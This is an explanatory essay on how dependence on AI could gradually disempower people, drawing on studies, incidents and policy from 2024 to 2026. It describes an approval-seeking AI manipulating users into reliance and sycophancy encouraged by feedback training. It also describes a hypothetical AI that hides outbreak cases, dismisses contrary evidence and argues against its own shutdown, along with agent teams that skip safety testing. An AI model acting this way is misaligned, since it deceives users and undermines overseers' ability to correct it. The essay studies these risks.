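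Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the increase may also have come from a change in who gave feedback or from users trusting AI more.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is worrying because AI companies train their models partly on what people approve of, which could encourage flattery. It might also mean that many people like being told what to do. The ratings can't settle this, since users may give them before they find out how the advice turned out.

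### How reliance could build up

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an AI that can only give advice might still gain power over someone. Suppose a woman starts asking an AI for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. In the model, her reliance is the fraction of the time that she follows the AI's advice instead of doing what she would have done without it. Her reliance grows when the AI's messages encourage it and can fade when they don't.

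Oberman measures a person's power by what she could guarantee whatever the AI advised. If she ignores the AI, she can guarantee everything she could achieve alone. If she follows its advice half the time, a bad adviser could spoil half her choices, so she has lost power even if the advice has been excellent so far.

Now suppose the AI's reward is her approval. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes her more reliant. Encouraging reliance loses the AI some approval now, but in the model, reliant people approve more of whatever the AI tells them later. The AI therefore gains from it only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's numerical example, encouraging reliance is worthwhile if the relationship starts afresh every 16 exchanges, but not if it does so every 15. If the relationship never starts afresh, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI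 would build reliance for 64 exchanges, until she obeyed it about 47% of the time, and then stop because the further gain would be too small.

Reliance builds up after release, so testing the AI beforehand could miss it, and this matters more than the exact numbers. A fixed cap on the AI's influence would limit how much more power the user could lose. Frequent resets would remove the AI's incentive, but also the memory that makes an assistant useful. Neither would undo the effects of bad advice the user had already taken.

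Oberman's definition of power is strict because it depends on the worst the AI could say, however good its actual advice is. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. It doesn't include the decline of the driver's own navigation skills either, which neither safeguard would prevent. The model explains how someone could gradually stop acting independently, but it isn't evidence that anyone has.

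### From individuals to humanity

The evidence is strongest for the effect on learning. Some students and programmers who let AI do the work learned less, according to tests given between a few minutes and about six weeks later. The only evidence that experienced people lose skills is a disputed study of 19 doctors over six months. As for judgement, a small proportion of Claude's users let it decide personal matters for them, but we don't know how many are worse off as a result.

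Even a large loss of skill and judgement among individuals wouldn't by itself show that humanity was losing power. Hardly anyone can repair a dialysis machine or audit a bank, and this does little harm as long as enough specialists can. Keeping a skill doesn't guarantee power either. England's handloom weavers still knew how to weave when power looms destroyed their livelihoods.

Effects on individuals would be more dangerous if they all pushed in the same direction. If most voters asked the same few AI models about a referendum, a shared bias could decide the result even if it changed few minds. Sharma and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen at work if people who let AI override their values outcompete those who work without it. Neither their study nor the learning trials measured such effects.

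Society could also lose a skill without any individual losing it. Today's specialists mostly learned by doing junior work, and Fan notes that economists have begun to model what happens if AI takes over that work. Firms are already hiring fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, though it isn't clear that AI is the reason. If that decline continued, today's experts could keep their skills until they retired, but there might then be too few people to check the AI's work.

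## Could a society that depends on AI still respond to a threat?

In an emergency, people may have to overrule AI systems or manage without them at short notice. How hard this is depends on the threat. If it comes from outside, as a new virus would, the AI systems still work and can help. If the AI systems themselves fail, people lose the tools they would normally use to deal with a failure. The worst case is that the aims of AI systems conflict with those of people, because the systems might then mislead anyone who tried to respond.

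### Four steps in a response

To respond to any threat, people have to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. The American military has a similar scheme for its command systems, "sense, make sense, act", and Fujimoto and Benz describe AI as central to the "make sense" step.

AI can improve every step of responding to a threat. It can help detect an outbreak by continuously monitoring test results from every hospital in a country. But if doctors stop reading the results because AI does, nobody may spot a strange pattern that the system wasn't designed to look for. AI can also help people understand a threat by comparing a new virus with every known one within minutes. But a country that relies on AI for this may have no scientists left who can tell when the comparison is misleading.

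AI can estimate the effects of dozens of policies before ministers decide. Ministers who can't follow the analysis can still reject it, but this would be hard to justify if the AI's last hundred recommendations were good. AI can then carry out the decision by rerouting deliveries and answering millions of questions from the public at once. After AI has done this work for years, there may be no staff who know how to do it.

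### An outbreak in a country that runs on related models

Suppose a country's laboratories, medical deliveries and public health advice all run on a few closely related AI models, and a new respiratory virus appears. It resembles an older virus that spread only from people who already felt ill, so the models wrongly predict that the new one does too. People who feel fine can also pass it on. Many health authorities made a similar mistake about COVID-19 in early 2020, partly because its relative SARS had spread mainly from visibly ill people.

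The laboratories' AI detects the virus within days, faster than people would have. But its explanation of how the virus spreads is wrong, so the health ministry's AI recommends isolating only people with symptoms. The minister asks another AI system for a second opinion, but that system runs on a related model and gives the same advice. Tests then go only to clinics that treat sick people, while a chatbot tells everyone who feels well to go to work. Since nobody tests people without symptoms, the data seem to confirm the mistake. If infections double every three days, the outbreak is 128 times as large after three weeks.

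This is so dangerous because the error is shared. If three laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of making the mistake, the chance that all three would make it would be 1 in 1,000. If they used the same model, that chance could be close to 1 in 10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that essential institutions in general may fail together when they share models.

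A single nurse could still expose the error by phoning patients and finding that several had caught the virus from a colleague who felt fine. With this information, the AI systems could correct their advice and send out tests faster than any human organisation. The country would need only a few people like the nurse and a minister willing to listen to them.

If the AI systems stopped working halfway through the outbreak, the country would need many more people to run the laboratories and deliver the medicine. Everyone would notice the failure at once, but the country would still have to find those people.

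Suppose instead that the systems have learned to keep the number of reported cases low, whatever happens to the patients. They might discourage testing, dismiss the nurse's evidence and advise the minister against switching them off. Other AI systems could help expose this, but only if they didn't have the same aim.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

Engineers have faced a smaller version of this problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where computers did the routine work and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers often automated these plants because they considered people unreliable, yet they left people the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

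An operator who only watches a machine gradually loses the skill of controlling it. When she has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so she needs to be more skilled than average. She also starts without a feel for what the machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, which nobody can do before an unexpected failure.

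Watching for trouble isn't easy either. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. And if a computer makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, checking in real time that it is following its rules is, as Bainbridge put it, an "impossible task" for that person.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and still had those skills. Bainbridge warned that later operators couldn't be expected to have them. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A company whose system hasn't failed for ten years is likely to see this spending as waste.

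On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off while the captain was resting, which left two junior pilots to fly by hand. Neither had trained to do this at high altitude. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and holding the plane steady would probably have been enough. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply and the plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The plane hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

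French investigators blamed the pilots' errors on poor training for highly automated aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012). Confusing cockpit displays also played a part. The accident shows how a fault that should have been manageable can become deadly when pilots have rarely had to manage one. Flying has still become much safer as automation has spread, so the accident is not an argument for flying airliners by hand.

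### Can AI systems check one another?

If people are poor at watching machines, other machines might do it better. But *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks autonomously, can check its work carefully when alone but become less careful in a team.

One of their tasks was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even treating only the patients who had sepsis would have cost over $1,400 per patient on average. The agents had to either exceed the budget or leave more than 5% of sepsis cases untreated.

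Software built by a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 59 percentage points, compared with about 35 for two other recent models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. But more capable models don't always do worse in teams. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

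Agents in teams tended to stick to their assigned part. They were less likely to test the finished sepsis software or to fix it if they saw that it would miss patients. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences account for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but less of the gap in the news task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Putting one agent in charge of overall safety and writing down the safety requirements worked much better.

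Both remedies are easy to apply, which is fairly good news. But the study tested only Anthropic's models, and someone has to know that a team needs the remedies. Without them, a government that put nine AI systems in charge of checking its power grid might get less checking than it would from one.

### Emergencies in 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. The case was largely a success for AI, as people often describe it.

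Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Outside experts found one of them in 2024 while auditing PHP's security, as Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, but nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server. PHP's small security team worked by consensus and feared that the wrong fix would break other software, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers used AI to build working attacks in 2026. These attacks helped people understand the danger, and the flaw could no longer be ignored.

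The response to the warning was messy, and many website operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the fix (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). InfoQ also reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes such reports of early attacks. Whittaker writes that a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted". Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of a disaster can't settle this, because we would expect it whether the industry overreacted or the fixes arrived just in time.

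Deciding was the slowest step, and people did it without AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and wants companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security.

AI may make this bottleneck worse by finding problems faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic publishes a ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some reports may have been recent, and attackers will probably never use most of these flaws. But an attacker's AI could find the same flaws, and the attacker could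 use them before maintainers fix them.

Speed can also leave people too little time to understand what they are deciding. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, a military AI system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

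The causes are still in dispute. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Many analysts can work at once, so nobody had to approve a target in 86 seconds. We therefore can't say that AI caused these deaths. But if the intelligence was outdated, the person approving the strike could have prevented it only with the time and the means to check that intelligence.

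### Could small harms add up to a collapse?

A society might also slowly lose its ability to respond, without noticing until a crisis came. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this possibility with a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms that interact and gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

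Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they see. Criminals can break into countless household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

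One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is mixed evidence, because the same connections allowed scientists to share the virus's genetic sequence within weeks and helped companies develop vaccines within a year.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the damage but none that limits it. After a serious blackout, for example, a government would normally spend more on protecting the grid. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects society to become less able to correct itself as the harms build up. Her hypothesis therefore holds only if most of these harms leave society weaker rather than better prepared. This could happen if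 they damaged the institutions that normally learn from disasters, or came too fast. The scenario shows how a collapse might happen but gives little reason to think it likely.

### Does AI make society safer overall?

People respond badly to many threats even when they don't depend on AI. They left a known flaw in PHP unfixed for two years and misjudged how COVID-19 spread. A society that refused to use AI might have many practised epidemiologists and still notice an outbreak weeks too late. AI could also help people keep their skills. Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators who rarely had to take over from automated systems, and AI could generate a different simulated outbreak or power failure for every training session.

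This argument is convincing for threats from outside, as long as some people can still recognise a bad answer. It is weaker when AI itself is the problem. A society could become better at handling ordinary emergencies but much worse at handling one that disabled its AI. Whether it could cope would depend on how it had set up its systems beforehand.

A society that depends on AI could respond better to a threat if its systems were different enough not to fail together. Buying models from three companies may not achieve this, since models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. A health ministry, for example, would have to test whether its models get the same cases wrong. People are useful here partly because they work in different ways. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge's paper, argues that designers wrongly treat this variability as a liability,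 even though few of their solutions would work without it.

Society would also need a way to keep essential services running without AI, and people who had practised using it. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a day each month, much as Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift. Patients on that ward might wait longer, but a backup plan that nobody has tried for five years may not work, and staff who have only read about a procedure may not be able to carry it out.

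Finally, somebody must have the authority to switch the AI off and be able to use that authority. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline during the PHP emergency. They could do this because most people can manage without a website for a day. An aircraft in the air is different because, as Bainbridge pointed out, somebody has to keep it stable. Electricity and food supplies are more like the aircraft, so a minister with the legal power to shut down the AI that runs them couldn't safely use that power unless people or other systems were ready to take over.

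### When lost capacity can't be rebuilt

People can often recover abilities they have lost. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers spent years re-creating the process and discovered that the original had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had understood. They succeeded because they had money, trained chemists and no immediate emergency.

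Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only when no realistic way to restore their influence remains. Until then, people may still be able to replace the systems or change the arrangement.

A society could fail to recover from losing an AI system if rebuilding took longer than people could survive without the system. Suppose AI runs a country's food distribution, shops and homes hold two weeks of food, and training enough people to take over would take six months. If the AI stopped working for good and no other country could help, many people would starve even if they had perfect manuals for distributing food.

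If the AI still worked and people wanted to replace it, they could train its replacements while it kept delivering food. Even if they knew little at the start, they could in principle end their dependence on it. But they would need the cooperation of whoever controlled the system, and an AI whose aims conflicted with theirs would have six months to stop them.

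## Would people notice in time and push back?

A country that could still replace its AI systems would do so only if enough people saw a reason to. In most accounts of gradual disempowerment, people either don't see the danger or see it and carry on anyway. But people have smashed machines, gone on strike and banned products over much smaller dangers than losing control of their civilisation.

### The missing resistance

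In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues both treat people as onlookers. In both, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and little counteracts this. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight about it.

People act on what they believe, even when it is wrong. A sound bank can fail if its customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička similarly argues that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public blames AI. Economists can't yet say whether AI is the reason firms hire fewer young people, but a political party can blame AI before they know.

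Beliefs can then turn into organised action. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines spread anyway. But the Swing Riots may have helped extend the vote. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured extending it.

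People threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from making them use AI. Jedlička also expects some people to oppose this resistance. Those whose jobs depend on AI companies, or who have grown attached to AI companions, might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists".

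Finally, countries differ in how they regulate AI and business. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protections for workers, China's government keeps tight control of its companies, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". If people in one large region kept their influence, people elsewhere could see what they had lost and copy the laws that had protected that region. This assumes that the region could withstand pressure from rivals that relied more on AI.

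The critique is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss voting, strikes and boycotts and argue that these will stop working as people become redundant. The screenwriters won because studios had no other way to get good scripts, and the Luddites' employers still needed workers too. These examples are a good reason to expect a fight over AI, but a weaker reason to expect people to win it once their work no longer matters.

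Resistance might even speed up the loss of freedom. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2025 paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that governments can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing but free time, and AI to help them campaign, he thinks a state that let them protest as effectively as they can now would collapse, so governments would restrict protest. This is speculative, and democracies already have millions of pensioners with free time without having had to take away their right to protest, though pensioners rarely protest in disruptive ways such as blocking roads.

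### A rupture caused by expecting AI

Writers on AI often speak of a "technological singularity", a point at which AI advances so fast that life changes beyond recognition. Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" could come first. By this he means a break in how society develops, caused by people expecting the technological singularity and acting as if it were already under way. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify.

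If he is right, a forecast of disempowerment could turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing it. In October 2026, CBS News took a very small step in that direction by reporting that researchers think the time to prepare is now.

But the same expectation could make things worse, because a government that believes the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest has a reason to hurry. Jedlička accepts that warnings might be ignored, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out with little warning, as many revolutions have.

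The idea of a social singularity is hard to test because nearly any outcome would fit it. It is still a useful correction to forecasts that extend present trends for thirty years and leave out how people will respond to the forecasts.

### Can people fix a slow problem as it appears?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests leaving most work on a gradual loss of human influence until later. If people lost influence slowly, researchers could watch it happen, understand it much better than they do now and use powerful AI to help design a response. He adds that if everyone stood to lose everything, everyone would have an enormous incentive to act. He considers work on AI takeovers and coups more urgent, because they might become obvious only when it was too late and powerful opponents would resist any attempt to stop them.

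This is sensible advice for problems that get harder to ignore as they grow, but disempowerment may not be one of them, because the gains come first. Firms and politicians who hand decisions to AI early benefit from it. Duvenaud expects AI advisers to make politicians represent their voters *better* in the short run, and thinks a long comfortable period might follow in which people have little power but also little to complain about.

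Many people who gained would also oppose any reversal. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud imagines a society in which everybody loves humans and wants them to have power. Even there, if AI surgeons were safer, putting a human surgeon in charge would look as irresponsible as letting a child operate on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". Patients would be right to choose the AI, and millions of such choices could leave the country with no human surgeons without anyone being deceived.

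People who notice the danger might also lose influence as a result. Davidson, arguing against his own view, suggests that they would start fewer AI companies and use AI less, and so become a smaller and poorer minority. Others would take their warnings as personal attacks.

Experts might also miss the problem because each gives a reasonable answer that relies on a system another expert is worried about. Kulveit's 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares discussions of the problem to a shell game, in which the ball is never under the cup the player picks. An economist asked about lost wages may say that the government will redistribute income. A political scientist asked why the government would do so may point to voters, and someone who studies how voters form opinions may hope that AI companies will build honest AI.

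Davidson's own notes somewhat follow this pattern. He relies on the state to tax AI systems if they ever earn much, on people's wealth to keep culture healthy, and on wealth, official positions and honest AI to control the state. These answers could all be right, but no single field is responsible for checking whether they would still hold if all of these institutions were weakening at the same time.

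Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments would be too busy with visible crises to respond to slow, invisible dangers, a habit called policy myopia. Suppose a ministry employs twenty economists to study long-term risks. Whenever a crisis fills the news, it moves a few of them to the emergency team, and others leave because they can never finish anything. After ten years nobody is left who could notice a slow decline in people's influence, and rebuilding the group would mean taking money from the current crisis. Meanwhile, the AI systems that have taken over the work keep pursuing the values people gave them years earlier, and the public finds those values increasingly hard to revise.

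In Sahoo's simulations, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest AI decisions and reserving some official attention for high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. These figures deserve little weight, because no post-AGI government exists to compare them with. Different assumptions about how fast skills decay or how well people rebuild them would give different results.

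The habit is real, as the two-year delay in fixing PHP shows. That case also supports Davidson, since people acted within months once they could see the danger. Disempowerment would be harder to demonstrate, because a loss of influence has no single visible failure like a server crash.

### Why CFCs disappeared and fossil fuels didn't

Societies have had mixed results in dealing with slow, invisible dangers. One success began in 1974, when two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays before their government banned most of them in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. Production of the chemicals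 it covers has since fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Scientists had warned the American president about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels even earlier, in 1965. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent dangerous climate change, but annual emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two thirds since then. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels as a technology whose long-term harm people understood only after they had come to depend on it. That is true of the coal age, but people have released more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, when they already knew about the problem.

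CFCs were easier to give up. A few companies made most of them, and those companies could sell the substitutes. Refrigerators kept working, so hardly anyone had to live differently. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which removed much of the advantage of staying out.

AI resembles CFCs in that a small number of companies make the most advanced models and chips, so governments know whom to regulate. In most other ways it is closer to fossil fuels. Almost every industry can use it, the benefits arrive before the harm, and a country that holds back alone bears the full loss. No substitute provides cheap expert judgement while leaving the judgement to people.

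Handing control to AI also differs from burning fossil fuels in two ways. Much of the damage from a tonne of coal falls on strangers and later generations, whereas people who hand over control lose some of their own influence, which gives them a stronger reason to object. But many officials may ask AI systems for advice on AI policy, which could weaken pushback, or help greatly if the advice is honest.

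### What people achieved in 2026

American states acted before Congress did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of $500 million. Illinois went further in July with the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

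Schools resisted more directly. In September, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) asks whether districts can enforce such bans.

In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding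 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

AI companies have also tried to shape the rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

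Companies often help write the laws they must obey, which fits the worry that economic power turns into political power. The episode also fits Jedlička's account, because critics objected and the company gave way on at least one point. But they could object only because someone had leaked the bill. A federal law that overrode state laws would also reduce the variety that Jedlička counts on, since Illinois could no longer try stricter rules than its neighbours.

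Most of this resistance was about harms other than redundancy. The state laws deal mainly with catastrophic accidents and misuse, while the lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry deal mainly with consumers and children. A company could comply with all these measures while its customers handed all their decisions to its models. The school bans are the most relevant to redundancy, because students who do their own work may keep the skills to check AI later.

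The measures could still help indirectly. Audits and whistleblowers give people outside the companies information they would need to object. The lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry show that elected and appointed officials are still willing to confront some of the richest companies in the world. But they are doing so while the economy still runs on human work, so we can't tell whether they would be as willing, or as able, if AI made people redundant.

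### What could people measure?

If no dramatic event signals the danger, people will need another way to see it coming. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people and AI systems each have over the economy, culture and politics. Duvenaud has described a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track this over time.

The labour share is the easiest economic measure to track, since governments already publish it, but it doesn't measure who controls the rest of the income. A statistical office could also record how much income goes to organisations that AI runs entirely, like the foundation in Kulveit's example.

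Decisions are harder to count. A bank could report that a human approves every loan, even if she clicks "yes" five hundred times a day. If she rarely overrules the AI, she may trust it blindly, or it may nearly always be right. The bank could find out by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong recommendation and seeing whether she catches it. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays.

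AI's share of what people watch, read and listen to is a more useful measure of its role in culture than its share of uploads. On Deezer, AI's share of new music is many times its share of streams. Even a measure of listening would leave out AI's influence on a human songwriter who takes every idea from a chatbot.

Researchers could test how well people understand the law by giving lawyers a tax code and some realistic cases, without AI, and measuring how often they reach the right answer and how long they take. If a task that took lawyers a day in 2026 took a month in 2036, legislators would probably be voting on laws they couldn't understand.

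All these measures need a starting point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if Kulveit and colleagues have misjudged how well institutions serve people now, the conclusions they draw from that judgement need to be reconsidered. Ordinary people's influence is already limited. In most democracies, a majority that wanted to close a particular data centre couldn't reliably do so. An index that wrongly assumed the public was once in control would show a decline that never happened.

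Nobody knows what level of any measure should cause alarm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and stop them. They point out that neither has an agreed measure. The gap may grow harmlessly if the safeguards began with plenty to spare, or it may already be too wide even if it is stable.

Suppose AI makes 10% of a government's important decisions with no real human review, and this share doubles every two years. It will reach 80% in six years. If people can no longer reverse course at that point, and passing and enforcing a law takes four years, they have to start work on the law when the share is 20%. Most people would probably see little cause for alarm then, because a person would still be in charge of four decisions out of five. If people can no longer reverse course once the share reaches 40%, they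 have to start today.

### How likely do researchers think it is?

The published estimates look far apart, partly because they cover different outcomes. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI *and die out as a result*, and a further 35% chance that it will go extinct after losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He counts these as separate events, so his total chance of extinction by about 2050 is 85%. If people survive the first AGI systems, his figures give them only a 23% chance of surviving the gradual loss of control. His estimates don't cover a world in which people live on comfortably without any influence.

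Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to the summary of his August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. The summary defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. People could survive this, and it needn't happen gradually. Four months earlier, the Doom Debates podcast episode *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) gave his figure as 85%, which suggests that neither number is precise.

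Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is "ten times less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a ratio, so the probability it implies depends on how likely those alternatives are. If someone put them at 30%, it would imply 3%. A world in which three hundred people ruled everyone else would count as extreme power concentration, even though most of humanity would have lost its influence.

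Critch and Davidson disagree even after allowing for these definitions. Critch thinks gradual extinction is more likely than extinction from an early loss of control, and he doesn't think obedient AI would prevent it. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power by doing so until they die out too. Some of them might want AI to replace humanity, while others would care only about short-term success. Davidson expects the people in power to see a disaster coming and agree on a way to stop it.

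One commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* takes a position closer to Davidson's, arguing that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The main difficulty would be agreeing that it was coming and on what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would leave years to use that help. Critch's 50% estimate therefore depends on people failing for a long time to prevent something nearly all of them oppose. People have failed in this way on climate change, though most of those who had to act had less at stake. The estimate would be easier to believe if it were for a comfortable loss of influence rather than extinction, because many people might not mind that loss enough to resist it.

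## Would redundancy be bad if AI served people well?

People might be right not to mind being redundant. Suppose AI systems do all the necessary work, divide the proceeds fairly and keep everyone safe and healthy, and nearly everyone is content. People in this world are no longer useful, because nothing important depends on their work. They may also have lost control of where society is going, and perhaps any way to regain it.

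These losses can happen separately. Pensioners keep their votes although nobody needs their work, while slaves had almost no say even though their owners depended on their labour. Loss of control can also be temporary. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over what the surgeon does, but regains it within hours.

### What would people do all day?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes a "post-instrumental" world, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it the easier problem. People would need a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation.

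Some evidence supports Bostrom's optimism about this. Unemployed people tend to be less satisfied with their lives, and not only because they are poorer. But the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. Much of the harm seems to come from feeling that one ought to be working. That feeling might fade if nobody worked.

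"Deep redundancy" is harder to live with. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that exercise people's muscles while they sleep, and machines that edit new knowledge into the brain. Nobody would need to jog to stay fit or take lessons to learn French. He thinks life could still be very good, full of pleasure and intense beauty. He also thinks AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". People could also give one another things to do. For example, a girl might want a cake baked by her father, which no machine could supply.

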